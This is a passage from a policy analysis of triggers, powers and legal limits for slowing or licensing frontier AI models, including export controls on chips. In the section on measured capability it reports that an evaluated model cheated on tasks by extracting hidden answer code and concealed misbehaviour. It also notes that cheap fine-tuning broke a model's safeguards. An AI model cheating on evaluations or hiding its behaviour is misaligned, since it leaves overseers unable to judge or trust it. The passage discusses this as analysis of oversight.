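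With model expansion, a developer trains a small model, enlarges it and continues training. The estimated saving is between 20 and 76 per cent. At the top of that range, a model that would normally need 4 × 10²⁵ operations would need

4 × 10²⁵ × (1 − 0.76) = 9.6 × 10²⁴,

which is again just below the EU threshold.

The last technique uses more compute when the model runs, for example by letting it work on a question for longer. Using 100 to 1,000 times the usual compute at run time can make up for about 100 times less compute in training. A model trained with 10²⁴ operations could then match one trained with 10²⁶. Each answer would cost far more, so the technique is impractical for a mass-market product but perhaps worthwhile for a government looking for one valuable software vulnerability.

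Pistillo and Villalobos would adjust the thresholds for all four techniques. This would help with reuse and expansion, where the developer knows how it built the model. Run-time compute is harder to include because users can decide how much to use after release. A compute threshold therefore works better for deciding which developers must test their models than which models are too dangerous to release.

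### Measured capability

Capability tests measure the danger more directly. In 2023 Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed using them as a trigger for the whole industry. They wrote for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group, and their scheme has five steps:

1. Developers or outside testers check frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and releasing that model and similar ones.
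3. Other developers learn of the result and pause their own similar work.
4. Researchers study the capability and add safeguards.
5. Developers resume once they meet agreed safety thresholds.

The scheme could rely on public pressure, an agreement between developers, a single auditor for all of them, or a law. In each version, one company's test result could stop its competitors, so a false alarm could halt several companies needlessly. Alaga and Schuett wanted a high threshold for that reason, but they also wanted to avoid passing a dangerous model. They left open where the threshold should be and how similar another model must be before its developer has to pause. In a survey they cite, 93 per cent of 51 experts agreed that developers should pause after finding "sufficiently dangerous capabilities", but leaving "sufficiently" undefined made this much easier to agree on.

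Testers have since developed better tests, but the strongest models' results are becoming harder to interpret. METR, which evaluates frontier models, estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same set-up (METR, 2026). In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

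| How METR scored the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the results | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | None given |

Suppose a law delayed every model with a time horizon above 24 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol could be released under the usual scoring method but would be delayed under either of the other two. Legislators could choose the method in advance, but the result might still be wrong. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so scoring the attempt as a failure can underestimate the model's ability.

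METR considered none of the three figures robust. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. OpenAI had supplied those scores and had the right to review METR's report before publication. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. An outside body would need its own legal right to test models and publish what it found.

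OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested a simpler measurement. On 22 November 2026 he proposed that developers agree on common limits based partly on perplexity, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text:

perplexity = 1 ÷ the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the pieces that actually came next.

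If a model gives probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 to two successive words, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is its inverse, 4. Lower perplexity means better prediction. Perplexity is quick to calculate, and there is no task for the model to cheat on. But it doesn't show whether a model can break into a computer, and it doesn't reflect the ability a model gains from tools or from more time to work. Pachocki didn't propose an initial limit or a starting date.

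### Elapsed time

A waiting period avoids most of these measurement problems. *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?*, a post on the LessWrong forum, suggests that developers agree to wait two weeks before their next frontier release. The wait would grow by two weeks with each release until it reached a ceiling, such as 12 weeks. Over six releases, the waits would come to

2 + 4 + 6 + 8 + 10 + 12 = 42 weeks.

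After that, each release would wait 12 weeks. This total assumes developers add the wait to the time they would have taken anyway. The post also describes the rule as a minimum gap between one developer's releases, which would delay releases much less. A developer that normally releases a model every five weeks would already satisfy the two- and four-week gaps. The other four gaps would add 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16 weeks.

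A rule that spaces out releases is easy to police because anyone can check a release date. But developers would need a compute or capability threshold to decide which releases count, or every small update would have to wait. A developer could also save up improvements and make each release a bigger step. The public would then get fewer new models without much change in the overall pace of improvement.

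A wait can also apply to a developer's own use of a new model. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive called for a legal speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable successors (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). The limit might make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model for this work (Common Dreams, 2026, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*). Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait on itself, according to the technology commentator Parekh (2026, *AI*).

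Some critics want a ban instead. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw AI that is too powerful for humans to control. Lorica (2026), who is generally cautious about new regulation, objects in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* that rules against self-improvement first need to define it. He asks whether they would cover an engineer who uses a coding agent to improve a training system, or an agent that runs experiments and picks the best results. A permanent ban would need a much clearer definition than a short wait, which can work with a rough one because a mistake causes a delay of only a few weeks.

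### Incidents

An accident or misuse gives a regulator evidence that something went wrong outside a test. California already requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger. A law could go further and suspend access to a model until its developer explains the incident and fixes the cause.

Such a trigger comes too late for the worst cases and might also respond to the wrong ones. The June order followed a report of a jailbreak that, by Anthropic's account, gave attackers nothing new. To tell a minor weakness from a serious failure, a regulator would need a severity scale like the one Anthropic and other companies are drafting for jailbreaks.

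The threat of suspension after a report could also discourage reporting, because it gives developers a reason to investigate less and to describe incidents as harmless. A law could reduce this problem by protecting whistleblowers and punishing concealment more severely than the incident.

A model with few reported incidents isn't necessarily safe. METR was partly reassured that OpenAI had detected GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating and its attempts to conceal misbehaviour, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice worse behaviour too. If later models showed much less of this behaviour, METR might become more worried, because the models could have learned to evade detection. A body that relied only on incidents would become less cautious in that case.

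### Shares of compute, older models and a ceiling on risk

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project set out four options for slowing development in the United States. It would start with the simplest and use either the second or the third, but not both.

1. **A pause.** Companies would have to spend 100 per cent of their compute on running existing models for outside customers, leaving none for training.
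2. **Minimum shares.** At least 70 per cent of compute would go to outside customers and 25 per cent to safety research that the company publishes.
3. **Older models only.** Companies could use AI in their research only if they had finished training it at least nine months earlier.
4. **A risk ceiling.** Outside assessors would estimate each company's risk of causing an existential catastrophe, and the government would set a maximum, such as 1 per cent a month.

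Under the second option, a company with a million chips would use 700,000 for customers and 250,000 for published safety research, leaving 50,000 for everything else, including training new models. Auditors with the same access as employees would check the shares. They wouldn't have to decide whether each experiment was about safety, because a company that used the safety share to improve its models would have to publish the results, and its competitors could use them. The AI Futures Project would start the safety share at about 5 per cent and raise it once the arrangement worked.

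Companies could still get round the limits. Before a pause, they could generate large amounts of training data to use afterwards. Under minimum shares, a company could sell computing time to a customer that produces training data, then buy the data. The AI Futures Project would therefore bar companies from buying AI-generated data or training on their customers' data.

The first two options slow development but encourage companies to give outsiders more access. A company that must use at least 70 per cent of its chips for customers will probably cut its prices to attract enough of them. This suits a government that worries mainly about what happens inside AI companies, but it would conflict with a limit on hosted access, because a company required both to serve more users and to turn some away might have to leave chips idle. The nine-month rule also favours early release, since a company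 could sell a new model to the public months before using it in its own research.

The risk ceiling comes closest to the purpose of these limits because it would reward a company for choosing a safer but slower method, whereas a fixed share of compute treats careful and careless companies alike. Amodei also wants companies to assess risk before each new training run and before using a model internally, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

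A limit of 1 per cent a month is less strict than it sounds. If three companies each ran that risk for 18 months, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be

1 − 0.99⁵⁴ ≈ 42 per cent.

The AI Futures Project chose the figure as an example of what the United States might achieve alone while staying ahead of China. It assumed a 75 per cent risk at full speed and about 40 per cent with the ceiling. For comparison, US aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

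Aviation regulators can also draw on data from decades of accidents and component tests, but AI assessors have no record of AI takeovers to learn from, so nobody can show that an estimate of 1 per cent is better than one of 3 per cent. The AI Futures Project would take a weighted average of several assessors' estimates. If three equally weighted assessors put a company's monthly risk at 0.2, 0.8 and 2.6 per cent, the average would be 1.2 per cent, and the company would have to slow down even though two of the three put it below the ceiling. A ceiling that depends this much on individual judgement is better suited to prompting a closer review than to stopping a company automatically.

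### Automatic or discretionary?

An automatic trigger takes effect once someone has established a fact, such as the size of a training run. A discretionary trigger also needs an official or a panel to decide that the facts justify a limit. Governments have accepted a nearly automatic stop on narcotics shipments. The International Narcotics Control Board applies it by comparing recorded imports with a published total, but AI has no equally clear quantity to compare.

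Fixed rules are harder to abuse than risk assessments. The AI Futures Project points out that a compute limit applies to every frontier company equally, while a hostile government could use risk assessments to punish a company it disliked. Corruption is also easier to prove when an official has ignored a clear breach than when an assessor has made a generous estimate.

However, a fixed rule can't take account of evidence that its authors didn't expect. An automatic rule would have had no clear way to handle METR's three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, but METR's staff could look at other evidence and reach a sensible conclusion. Waiting for people to decide is also risky. The AI Futures Project would begin strict limits at about the point where companies would rather dismiss all their human programmers than give up AI. It acknowledges that AI might pass more dangerous milestones before everyone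 agrees that it has passed this one.

The two kinds of trigger can work together. A compute threshold or a bad test result could automatically start a short delay, and officials could extend it only by publishing reasons before a deadline. A false alarm would then delay a release by a few weeks, and the government couldn't hold a model back indefinitely by doing nothing.

A limit also needs a condition for ending it. Pachocki would keep his limits until researchers reached a "concrete milestone" in understanding and monitoring AI, but he hasn't said what that milestone would be. Anthropic postponed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, and said it would wait longer if its security work was unfinished. That condition is sensible for a company to set itself, but an outside body would have to define "finished" precisely enough for the company to know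 what it must do.

### An expert panel to verify AGI

For several months, an agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI relied on an outside panel. Since 2019, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology had depended on whether OpenAI had achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which is difficult to apply in a contract. A 2023 agreement reportedly used a financial test instead, requiring systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits, as Willison (2026) recounts in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*.

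In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI (Microsoft, 2025). Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would also end then, or in 2030 if that came first.

The panel has almost certainly lost its role. The companies said in February 2026 that the definition and process were unchanged, but they amended their agreement on 27 April. Microsoft (2026) says that OpenAI's payments now continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and that Microsoft has a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032. Willison, the news site The Decoder and the analysts at Directions on Microsoft (2026) all conclude that the AGI condition is gone. The announcement doesn't mention the panel or the research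 methods, and the full contract isn't public, so some part of the old clause may remain, though it no longer affects the payments.

The panel would have been a poor model for a safety body because it could act only after OpenAI had declared AGI. That made sense in a commercial contract, where OpenAI stood to gain from a declaration and the panel protected Microsoft from a premature one. But a developer that would face a delay or a stop stands to lose by declaring that its model has crossed the threshold, so it may never do so. Experts who enforce a safety limit would need the right to open a case themselves and to examine the model without the developer's permission.

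## Which powers should the body hold in reserve?

A trigger only opens a case, and the body's powers determine what it can do next. For every frontier model, developers would notify the body of a planned release, and it would test the model and publish its findings. It would hold in reserve the powers to extend a review, refuse a release, cap the number of users or chips, or withdraw existing customers' access, because using them can cost a company much of a model's income.

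### Who may use each power, and on what grounds

OpenAI's June 2026 proposal would give CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, only everyday powers. CAISI would evaluate the most capable models before release and recommend changes. The developer would decide whether to go ahead, then publish the findings and its response. The Institute for Security and Technology compares this to "a well-funded government red team", a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses. The institute accepts that publicity and the threat of lawsuits could be enough for most risks, but they come too late for the worst ones, because awarding damages doesn't undo a catastrophe.

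Some members of Congress want stronger powers. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that Senate negotiators were drafting a power to block releases. The American AI Security Act, which two House members introduced on 10 November, would make developers give the NSA access to covered models before release. Developers would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deploying a model, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

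Anthropic has given members of Congress a narrower draft. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that only the Commerce Department could try to stop a model, and only by asking a federal judge in Washington. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds support in both parties for some frontier AI rules but says divided government will probably make their scope and timing uncertain.

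| Reserved power | Example | Who may use it | On what finding | For how long | Who can overturn it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extending a review | De Mooy's proposal | The reviewing agency | A written reason, such as a need for more evidence | A fixed period | Another government authority, on appeal |
| Refusing a release | Anthropic's draft bill | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | A foreseeable danger in the near term: damage above $1 billion, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries | As long as the judge's order lasts | Normally a higher court |
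| Capping transfers | The January 2026 rule on chips for China | BIS | None about the individual sale, since the ceiling is always half of the chip's US sales | Until BIS changes the rule | BIS or Congress, since courts have little power to review it |
| Withdrawing access | The June 2026 order to Anthropic | The Commerce Secretary | A risk that foreign military intelligence services would obtain the models | Until the department lifted it, after 18 days | The department, and perhaps a court |

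The June order combined the most drastic power, withdrawal, with the weakest conditions. Withdrawal disrupts people who already depend on a model, so it should require a finding at least as strong as refusal does, and it should have an end date. An emergency might justify acting before a judge has heard the case, but only for a few days.

Withdrawal also works only for hosted models. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, points out that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. NTIA, a Commerce Department agency, has described an approach in which the government would monitor open-weight models and remain able to respond to new dangers, though it couldn't recall the weights.

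Officials can also use a power that no law gives them. In spring 2026 Anthropic wanted to let more companies use Mythos through its cybersecurity programme, and the White House refused. Anthropic complied, though the commentator thezvi doubted in *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins* that the government had any legal authority over the decision. In June the government was approving GPT-5.6's first users "customer by customer", according to a Guardian report quoted in SAN's *The US has classified code as weapons before*.

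De Mooy would restrict officials to five outcomes, each with written reasons: release, release with conditions, limited deployment, a fixed delay to gather evidence, or a restriction under a named legal power. These rules would help only if officials also had to record informal requests to delay a model, since otherwise they could avoid the list by asking for a delay informally.

### When a deadline passes

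Under OpenAI's proposal, CAISI would have a legal deadline for each evaluation. If it ran out of time because it lacked staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. The Institute for Security and Technology objects that the requirement would then be weakest when CAISI was busiest. The American AI Security Act similarly allows 30 days for a review and a possible 30-day extension, after which the developer may deploy the model if the government hasn't finished.

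There are good reasons to release a model by default if the agency makes no decision. Otherwise, the agency could block a release indefinitely by doing nothing, and would never have to defend a decision. De Mooy supports release by default for this reason, and would make the government name a legal power to hold a model longer. Developers also earn much of a model's income in its first months, so a delay could lose them money.

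If a model is released automatically when the agency misses its deadline, the developer benefits from delay. A company could submit a model when the agency was already overloaded, or answer its questions slowly. The law could pause the deadline while the agency waited for information, though officials might then ask unnecessary questions to gain time. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests either matching the agency's funding to its workload or replacing automatic release with a time-limited extension.

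The better default depends on whether someone can reverse a mistake. If the body can withdraw a hosted model later, releasing it after one extension is a reasonable risk. The release of model weights should wait for a decision, because the body can't withdraw them once they are published.

### How capacity sets the pace

A simple queue shows how much depends on the agency's size. This example is illustrative and doesn't describe any real agency. Suppose one team reviews models in the order they arrive. It can complete an average of one review a month, but the length of each review varies randomly, and developers submit models at random times. The average time from submission to the end of the review, in months, is

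1 ÷ (capacity − arrivals),

with both capacity and arrivals in models per month. If developers submit 0.5 models a month, the average is 1 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 2 months. At 0.8 models a month, it's 1 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 5 months. The review itself still takes a month on average, so a typical model spends the other four waiting.

The same assumptions give the share of reviews that would miss a deadline, if the team finished every review eventually.

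| Capacity per month | Arrivals per month | Average time | Unfinished after one month | Unfinished after two months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 months | 61% | 37% |
| 1 | 0.8 | 5 months | 82% | 67% |
| 1.25 | 0.8 | 2.2 months | 64% | 41% |

An arrival rate of 0.8 models a month isn't extreme. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier developers. If each submitted two models a year, the team would receive about 0.83 a month.

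If models ship when the deadline passes, the agency's capacity determines how many get a full review in time. With 0.8 arrivals and a two-month limit, like the one in the American AI Security Act, two-thirds would go on sale before their reviews were finished. If models have to wait for their reviews, capacity determines how fast they reach the public. Either way, a government could change the policy by changing the agency's budget, without announcing a decision about any model.

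A real agency could run several teams and deal with small updates quickly, so its delays would be different, but they would still grow steeply as the workload approached its capacity. For the same reason, a modest increase in capacity can shorten delays a lot. The 25 per cent increase in the table cuts the average time by more than half. Money alone might not buy that increase. A draft House bill implies about $100 million a year for CAISI, but the Institute for Security and Technology expects skilled staff to be harder to get than computing power, because AI companies pay much more.

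### Are model weights speech?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech, and American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are government measures that stop speech before anyone has heard it. If publishing model weights counts as speech, a release licence is a prior restraint. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unsettled whether publishing weights is speech, but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections anyway.

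Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think model weights are probably not protected as speech. Engineers read and discuss training algorithms, but nobody discusses a model's billions of learned numbers one by one, and those numbers work as instructions to a machine. Mark (2025), in a related page, *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, calls the analysis a starting point and notes that it lies outside the publisher's expertise. Daniel Bernstein's 1990s encryption case doesn't settle the matter, since it concerned source code written for people to read, and the appeal court withdrew its ruling in his favour.

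A developer could instead base a First Amendment challenge on the model's answers. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, contends that Americans have a right to receive information whatever its source, and that companies make protected editorial choices when they select training data and set a model's limits. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* replies that a model's answers often don't express anything a person meant to say, but it accepts that some AI laws could still violate the First Amendment. Barthold's argument about readers is harder to dismiss than the one about editorial choices, because a ban on releasing a model also keeps people from reading its answers, even if the weights themselves aren't speech.

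A complete ban on publication would face the hardest legal test. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Mark and Scher take from that case the standard that the government may block publication only if it threatens "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. In 1979 a lower court stopped a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information, so no higher court ruled on it.

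Licensing is easier to defend if it includes the right procedures. The main precedent is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). A Baltimore cinema owner had shown a film without submitting it to the state's censors, who admitted they would have approved it. The Court overturned his conviction because the system lacked three protections:

1. The censor must prove that the law allows it to ban the film.
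2. Within a short, fixed period, the censor must either grant a licence or go to court. Any restraint before the court rules must be as brief as possible.
3. The court must reach a final decision promptly.

The Court reasoned that a censor's job is to censor, so he may care less about free speech than a judge would. Maryland's highest court had overturned the censors in every reported case. But in the only one that showed how long an appeal took, the film's distributor waited four months for a first ruling and six for final approval. Most cinema owners wouldn't find it worth fighting that long over one film.

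In 1968 the U.S. Supreme Court applied the same rule to Chicago's film licences. The city could take 50 to 57 days before going to court, and nothing guaranteed a prompt ruling after that. The American AI Security Act's 60 days would be slightly longer, although judges might accept that testing an AI model takes more time than reviewing a film.

Mark and Scher add that the law needs clear standards for approving or refusing a model. They also note that in 2002 the Supreme Court exempted a permit system for events in Chicago's parks from the film-licensing protections, because it applied regardless of what the organisers wanted to say. A licence that depended on whether a model could break into computers might qualify for similar treatment, but one that depended on whether the model would explain how to make a biological weapon looks more like a rule about content. If courts treated it that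 way, the government would have to show a compelling reason and restrict little more speech than necessary. It could cite a 2010 ruling in which the Court upheld a ban on training terrorist groups, even in peaceful negotiation, without requiring proof that the groups were about to attack.

Anthropic's draft bill fits these cases best, because the government would have to persuade a judge before it could stop a model. The June order would fare badly under them, because it took effect at once and left Anthropic to challenge it. The cases also limit what the default can be when the deadline passes. A US law could make open weights keep waiting, but it would be much safer legally if it required the agency to go to court by the deadline.

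Everyday powers can have this problem too. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) warn in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* that courts may object to state laws requiring AI companies to disclose information, because the First Amendment can also protect people from being forced to speak.

### Special shares and security monitors

Governments already hold reserved powers over some companies. A golden share lets a government veto certain decisions even if it owns no other shares in the company. Britain kept one in the engine maker Rolls-Royce and uses it to limit foreign ownership.

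The design of a reserve power can affect whether a court accepts it. In June 2002, the European Court of Justice rejected France's special share in the oil company Elf-Aquitaine because investors couldn't tell when the government would refuse permission. On the same day, it accepted Belgium's special shares in two energy companies. The Belgian minister could oppose only certain decisions about strategic assets, had to act within strict time limits and give reasons, and could be challenged in court.

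The United States obtained a golden share in U.S. Steel when Japan's Nippon Steel bought the company in June 2025. The share gave the president a veto over steps such as moving the headquarters or closing certain plants early. In September 2025 U.S. Steel planned to stop processing steel at a plant in Illinois, but reversed its decision after Commerce Secretary Lutnick reportedly warned that the president would use his veto.

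A similar share in an AI company could require the company to get government consent before publishing its most capable weights or moving them abroad. The government could use this power quickly because it wouldn't need to prove that a model was dangerous. The main weakness is that the share wouldn't bind the company's competitors unless the government obtained a share in each of them.

Security monitors provide information more than control. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which the Treasury leads, reviews foreign purchases of American companies. It can let a purchase go ahead if the companies sign a security agreement, which may require them to pay for a government-approved outside monitor. The monitor checks compliance and reports to the government. In 2024 CFIUS announced a $60 million penalty against the mobile phone company T-Mobile for failing to prevent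 unauthorised access to sensitive data and failing to report some incidents promptly.

A monitor inside an AI company could tell an outside body about dangerous models before their release, including models the company used only internally. The monitor couldn't stop a release alone, so the arrangement would also need a reserved power to block one. CFIUS has such a power behind it because the president can block a purchase or order the buyer to sell. This power also helps CFIUS get round its legal deadlines. When it needs more time than the law allows, companies often withdraw and resubmit their application, which restarts the review period. Withdrawing is formally voluntary, but companies know that CFIUS might otherwise recommend blocking the deal.

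### A power misused, or never used

A government can use a reserved power to punish a company it dislikes. CounterPunch's *If the US Government Won't Respect Freedom of Speech* (2026) alleges that the June order was revenge for Anthropic's earlier dispute with the military. No published evidence proves this, but Anthropic couldn't disprove the government's security concern because it hadn't seen the evidence for it.

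In 2012 President Obama used the foreign-investment rules to order Ralls, a company with Chinese owners, to sell its wind-farm projects near a US Navy site in Oregon. A federal appeals court ruled in 2014 that Ralls should have received the unclassified evidence and a chance to answer it. The court didn't question the president's judgement about national security. An AI developer with the same right could correct technical mistakes in the unclassified evidence, but it couldn't answer classified evidence.

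Anthropic's draft bill adds another safeguard by barring every other federal agency from suspending a model. Officials who failed to persuade the judge couldn't then use an export order to get the same result. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this rule, but the rule would also protect other developers.

The opposite danger is that nobody uses the power when it's needed. Stopping a model does immediate harm, which the company and its customers will complain about, while nobody sees a disaster that was prevented. Britain held a special share in the car maker Jaguar that prevented any investor from owning more than 15 per cent until the end of 1990. When Ford wanted to buy the company in 1989, the government gave up the restriction early. That may have been right for Jaguar, which needed money, but it shows how easily a government can abandon a protection once a buyer and the shareholders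 both want a deal. Similarly, the narcotics board has not used its power to recommend an embargo.

A high threshold protects companies from abuse but makes this second danger worse. Under Anthropic's draft, officials who expected a model to cause $500 million in damage, but no deaths or serious injuries, couldn't ask the judge to stop it. Smaller powers would help, because an official who hesitates to ban a model might still extend its review by two weeks or limit it to selected users.

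The law could also make it harder to ignore a warning. Anthropic's draft would require outside evaluators to notify the Commerce Department within 72 hours of any imminent danger of the kinds it lists. Congress could add a deadline for the department to act or explain in writing why it hadn't. If the agency stopped reporting on its reviews, De Mooy would refer the matter to an inspector general or Congress, and would let the agency's power expire if the failures continued. The threat of expiry would discourage secrecy, but letting the power expire could leave the public unprotected because an agency had failed to file reports. Congress could avoid this by replacing the officials responsible and leaving the agency's power in place.

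## How can obligations be tied to what is actually transferred?

After a government lets chips or a model go abroad, it depends on the recipient to keep its promises. A promise can cover the item delivered, everything the recipient has, or particular uses. Choosing among these scopes is harder for AI than for nuclear fuel, because a recipient can use one model to build another that contains none of the original file.

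### The item, the recipient or the use

Suppose a country already owns 500,000 AI chips and wants to import 10,000 more. An obligation tied to the imported items would cover only the new chips, about 2 per cent of the total. The country could run hospital software on the new chips and use its existing ones for the work that worries the supplier.

A recipient-wide duty, like full-scope nuclear safeguards, would cover all 510,000 chips. The country would have to open 51 chips to inspection for every one it received, so it might well refuse and buy elsewhere. A country with no other chips would give up nothing extra. Suppliers can therefore get recipient-wide duties most easily from countries with the fewest other chips.

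A use-based duty forbids certain activities, such as training models for a foreign army. It addresses the danger most directly, but a data centre can switch its chips to another job within minutes, so a check at delivery proves little about later use. The US data-centre rule of November 2026 is mainly use-based and leaves most of the continuing checks to private companies. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), an exporter shipping without a licence must warn the recipient that a later switch to a restricted use would need authorisation.

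### Chips

Obligations attached to specific items suit chips well because chips can still be counted after delivery. A supplier can require the recipient to report where the chips are, ask before reselling them, and check who rents them. In April 2026, Ansari rated how close the technical methods for verifying such promises were to being usable.

| Method | What it can show | Readiness | Main weakness |
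|---|---|---|---|
| Site inspection | Which chips are in a building | Works today | Takes many staff and isn't continuous |
| Cloud billing records | Who rented chips, and for how long | Works today | Misses companies that use their own chips |
| Power metering | That a large cluster is running | Works today, roughly | Can't tell AI training from climate modelling |
| Chip registry | Who should have each chip | Near-term | Relies on owners to report transfers |
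| Location check by software | Roughly where a chip is | Near-term | Doesn't show who is using the chip |
| Operation counter on the chip | How much computing the chip has done | Design only | No working prototype |
| Off-switch on the chip | Nothing, but it could stop a chip whose licence had expired | Design only | Many governments would reject foreign control |

A location check works by timing a reply. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, so the reply time sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

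maximum distance = speed of light × reply time ÷ 2.

If a server in Abu Dhabi gets a chip's reply in 2 milliseconds, the chip is at most 300,000 × 0.002 ÷ 2 = 300 km away. A reply from Beijing, about 6,000 km away, would take at least 40 milliseconds. Delaying the reply only makes the chip look farther away, so a smuggler would have to extract the chip's secret key and put it in another device near the server. Ansari cites an estimate that a worldwide system would need several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years, very little compared with the price of the chips.

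However, a chip in Abu Dhabi could pass every location check while a company in Beijing rented it. Limits on renting also need customer checks, but a customer can split its orders among several cloud companies. Ansari describes a proposal for each company to add up a customer's chip-hours and raise a warning as the total approaches a threshold, without looking at the customer's data. This would catch split orders only if the companies, or an outside body, combined the totals.

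### Weights held by a recipient

A recipient may want a copy of the model on its own territory, so that its data stays there or its hospitals can still use the model if a cable breaks. The supplier would then want secure hosting, limits on copying and regular inspection. These protections must be in place before delivery, because inspecting the authorised copy can't prove that no other copy exists.

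Some chips, including Nvidia's H100, can process data in a trusted execution environment, a protected area that even the machine's owner can't read. But Ansari found that this protection didn't yet extend to work spread across several chips, which large models need. Researchers have also repeatedly found ways into similar protected areas in ordinary processors.

A simpler precaution is to limit how much data can leave the site. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the learned numbers in its weights. At half a byte each, a model of that size takes up 1.4 terabytes. If the site could send out only 10 gigabytes a day, copying the weights over the network would take at least 140 days. The same 10 gigabytes would hold two million answers of 5,000 characters, so ordinary users would hardly notice the limit. The limit wouldn't stop an employee from walking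 out with a disk, so the site would also need guards and equipment checks. Having the supplier's own staff run the site would reduce this risk further but make the recipient more dependent on the supplier.

### Hosted access

Hosted access requires less from the recipient, because the supplier can check who its customers are, log how they use the model, and withdraw access if they break the rules. Customer checks identify the account holder but not everyone who reads the answers. Logs can reveal unusually heavy use, but they may contain medical records or government secrets, which a foreign government may not want an American company to keep. An independent body in the recipient's country could hold the logs and release them only on agreed grounds.

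Some suppliers also let customers fine-tune a hosted model. Gomes cites research in which fine-tuning on ten harmful examples through OpenAI's service, for less than $0.20, was enough to compromise a model's safeguards. A check on the original model is therefore weak evidence about the safety of a customer's version. The supplier should have to test that version too, since it still controls the computers that run it.

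### The agreement with the United Arab Emirates

The United States and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) announced an AI partnership in May 2025. It includes a campus of data centres in Abu Dhabi with a planned power capacity of 5 gigawatts. Official statements describe these terms:

- **Who gets the computing power.** It is "reserved for US hyperscalers and approved cloud service providers", according to the US Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). Hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies. American companies will operate the data centres, and the two governments will work together on customer checks.
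- **Security.** Emirati organisations that acquire the technology must follow physical and cyber security rules, with regular audits, outside validation and oversight by both governments. The UAE's ambassador in Washington, Al Otaiba (2025), in *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership*, names neither the auditors nor the penalty for failing an audit.
- **Investment.** The UAE will build or finance American data centres "at least as large and as powerful as those in the UAE", according to a White House statement quoted in KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*. It will also bring its national security rules closer to those of the United States.

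The Commerce Department's announcement does not specify the number of chips. Malay Mail (2025), citing two unnamed sources, reported that a preliminary agreement would let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, possibly until 2030, with 100,000 a year going to the Emirati company G42. The first Nvidia chips had arrived by May 2026, according to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*.

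The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), which took effect in July 2026, sets the legal terms and makes access depend on who receives the chips. UAE government agencies need no licence, and neither do eight American companies, including Microsoft and OpenAI, or their subsidiaries. The agencies' approval doesn't extend to state-owned companies or government contractors. The Emirati companies G42 and Core42 are approved until 6 April 2027 and must apply to keep their status if they haven't become American companies by then. Other companies can apply too, and the Commerce Secretary has 30 days to decide.

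The rule does not limit how many chips approved companies can import. They must still obey US controls on how they use the chips, which now include the November limit on serving Chinese customers. G42 can therefore import 100,000 chips without a licence, but it would need one to rent more than about 760 H100s to Chinese companies.

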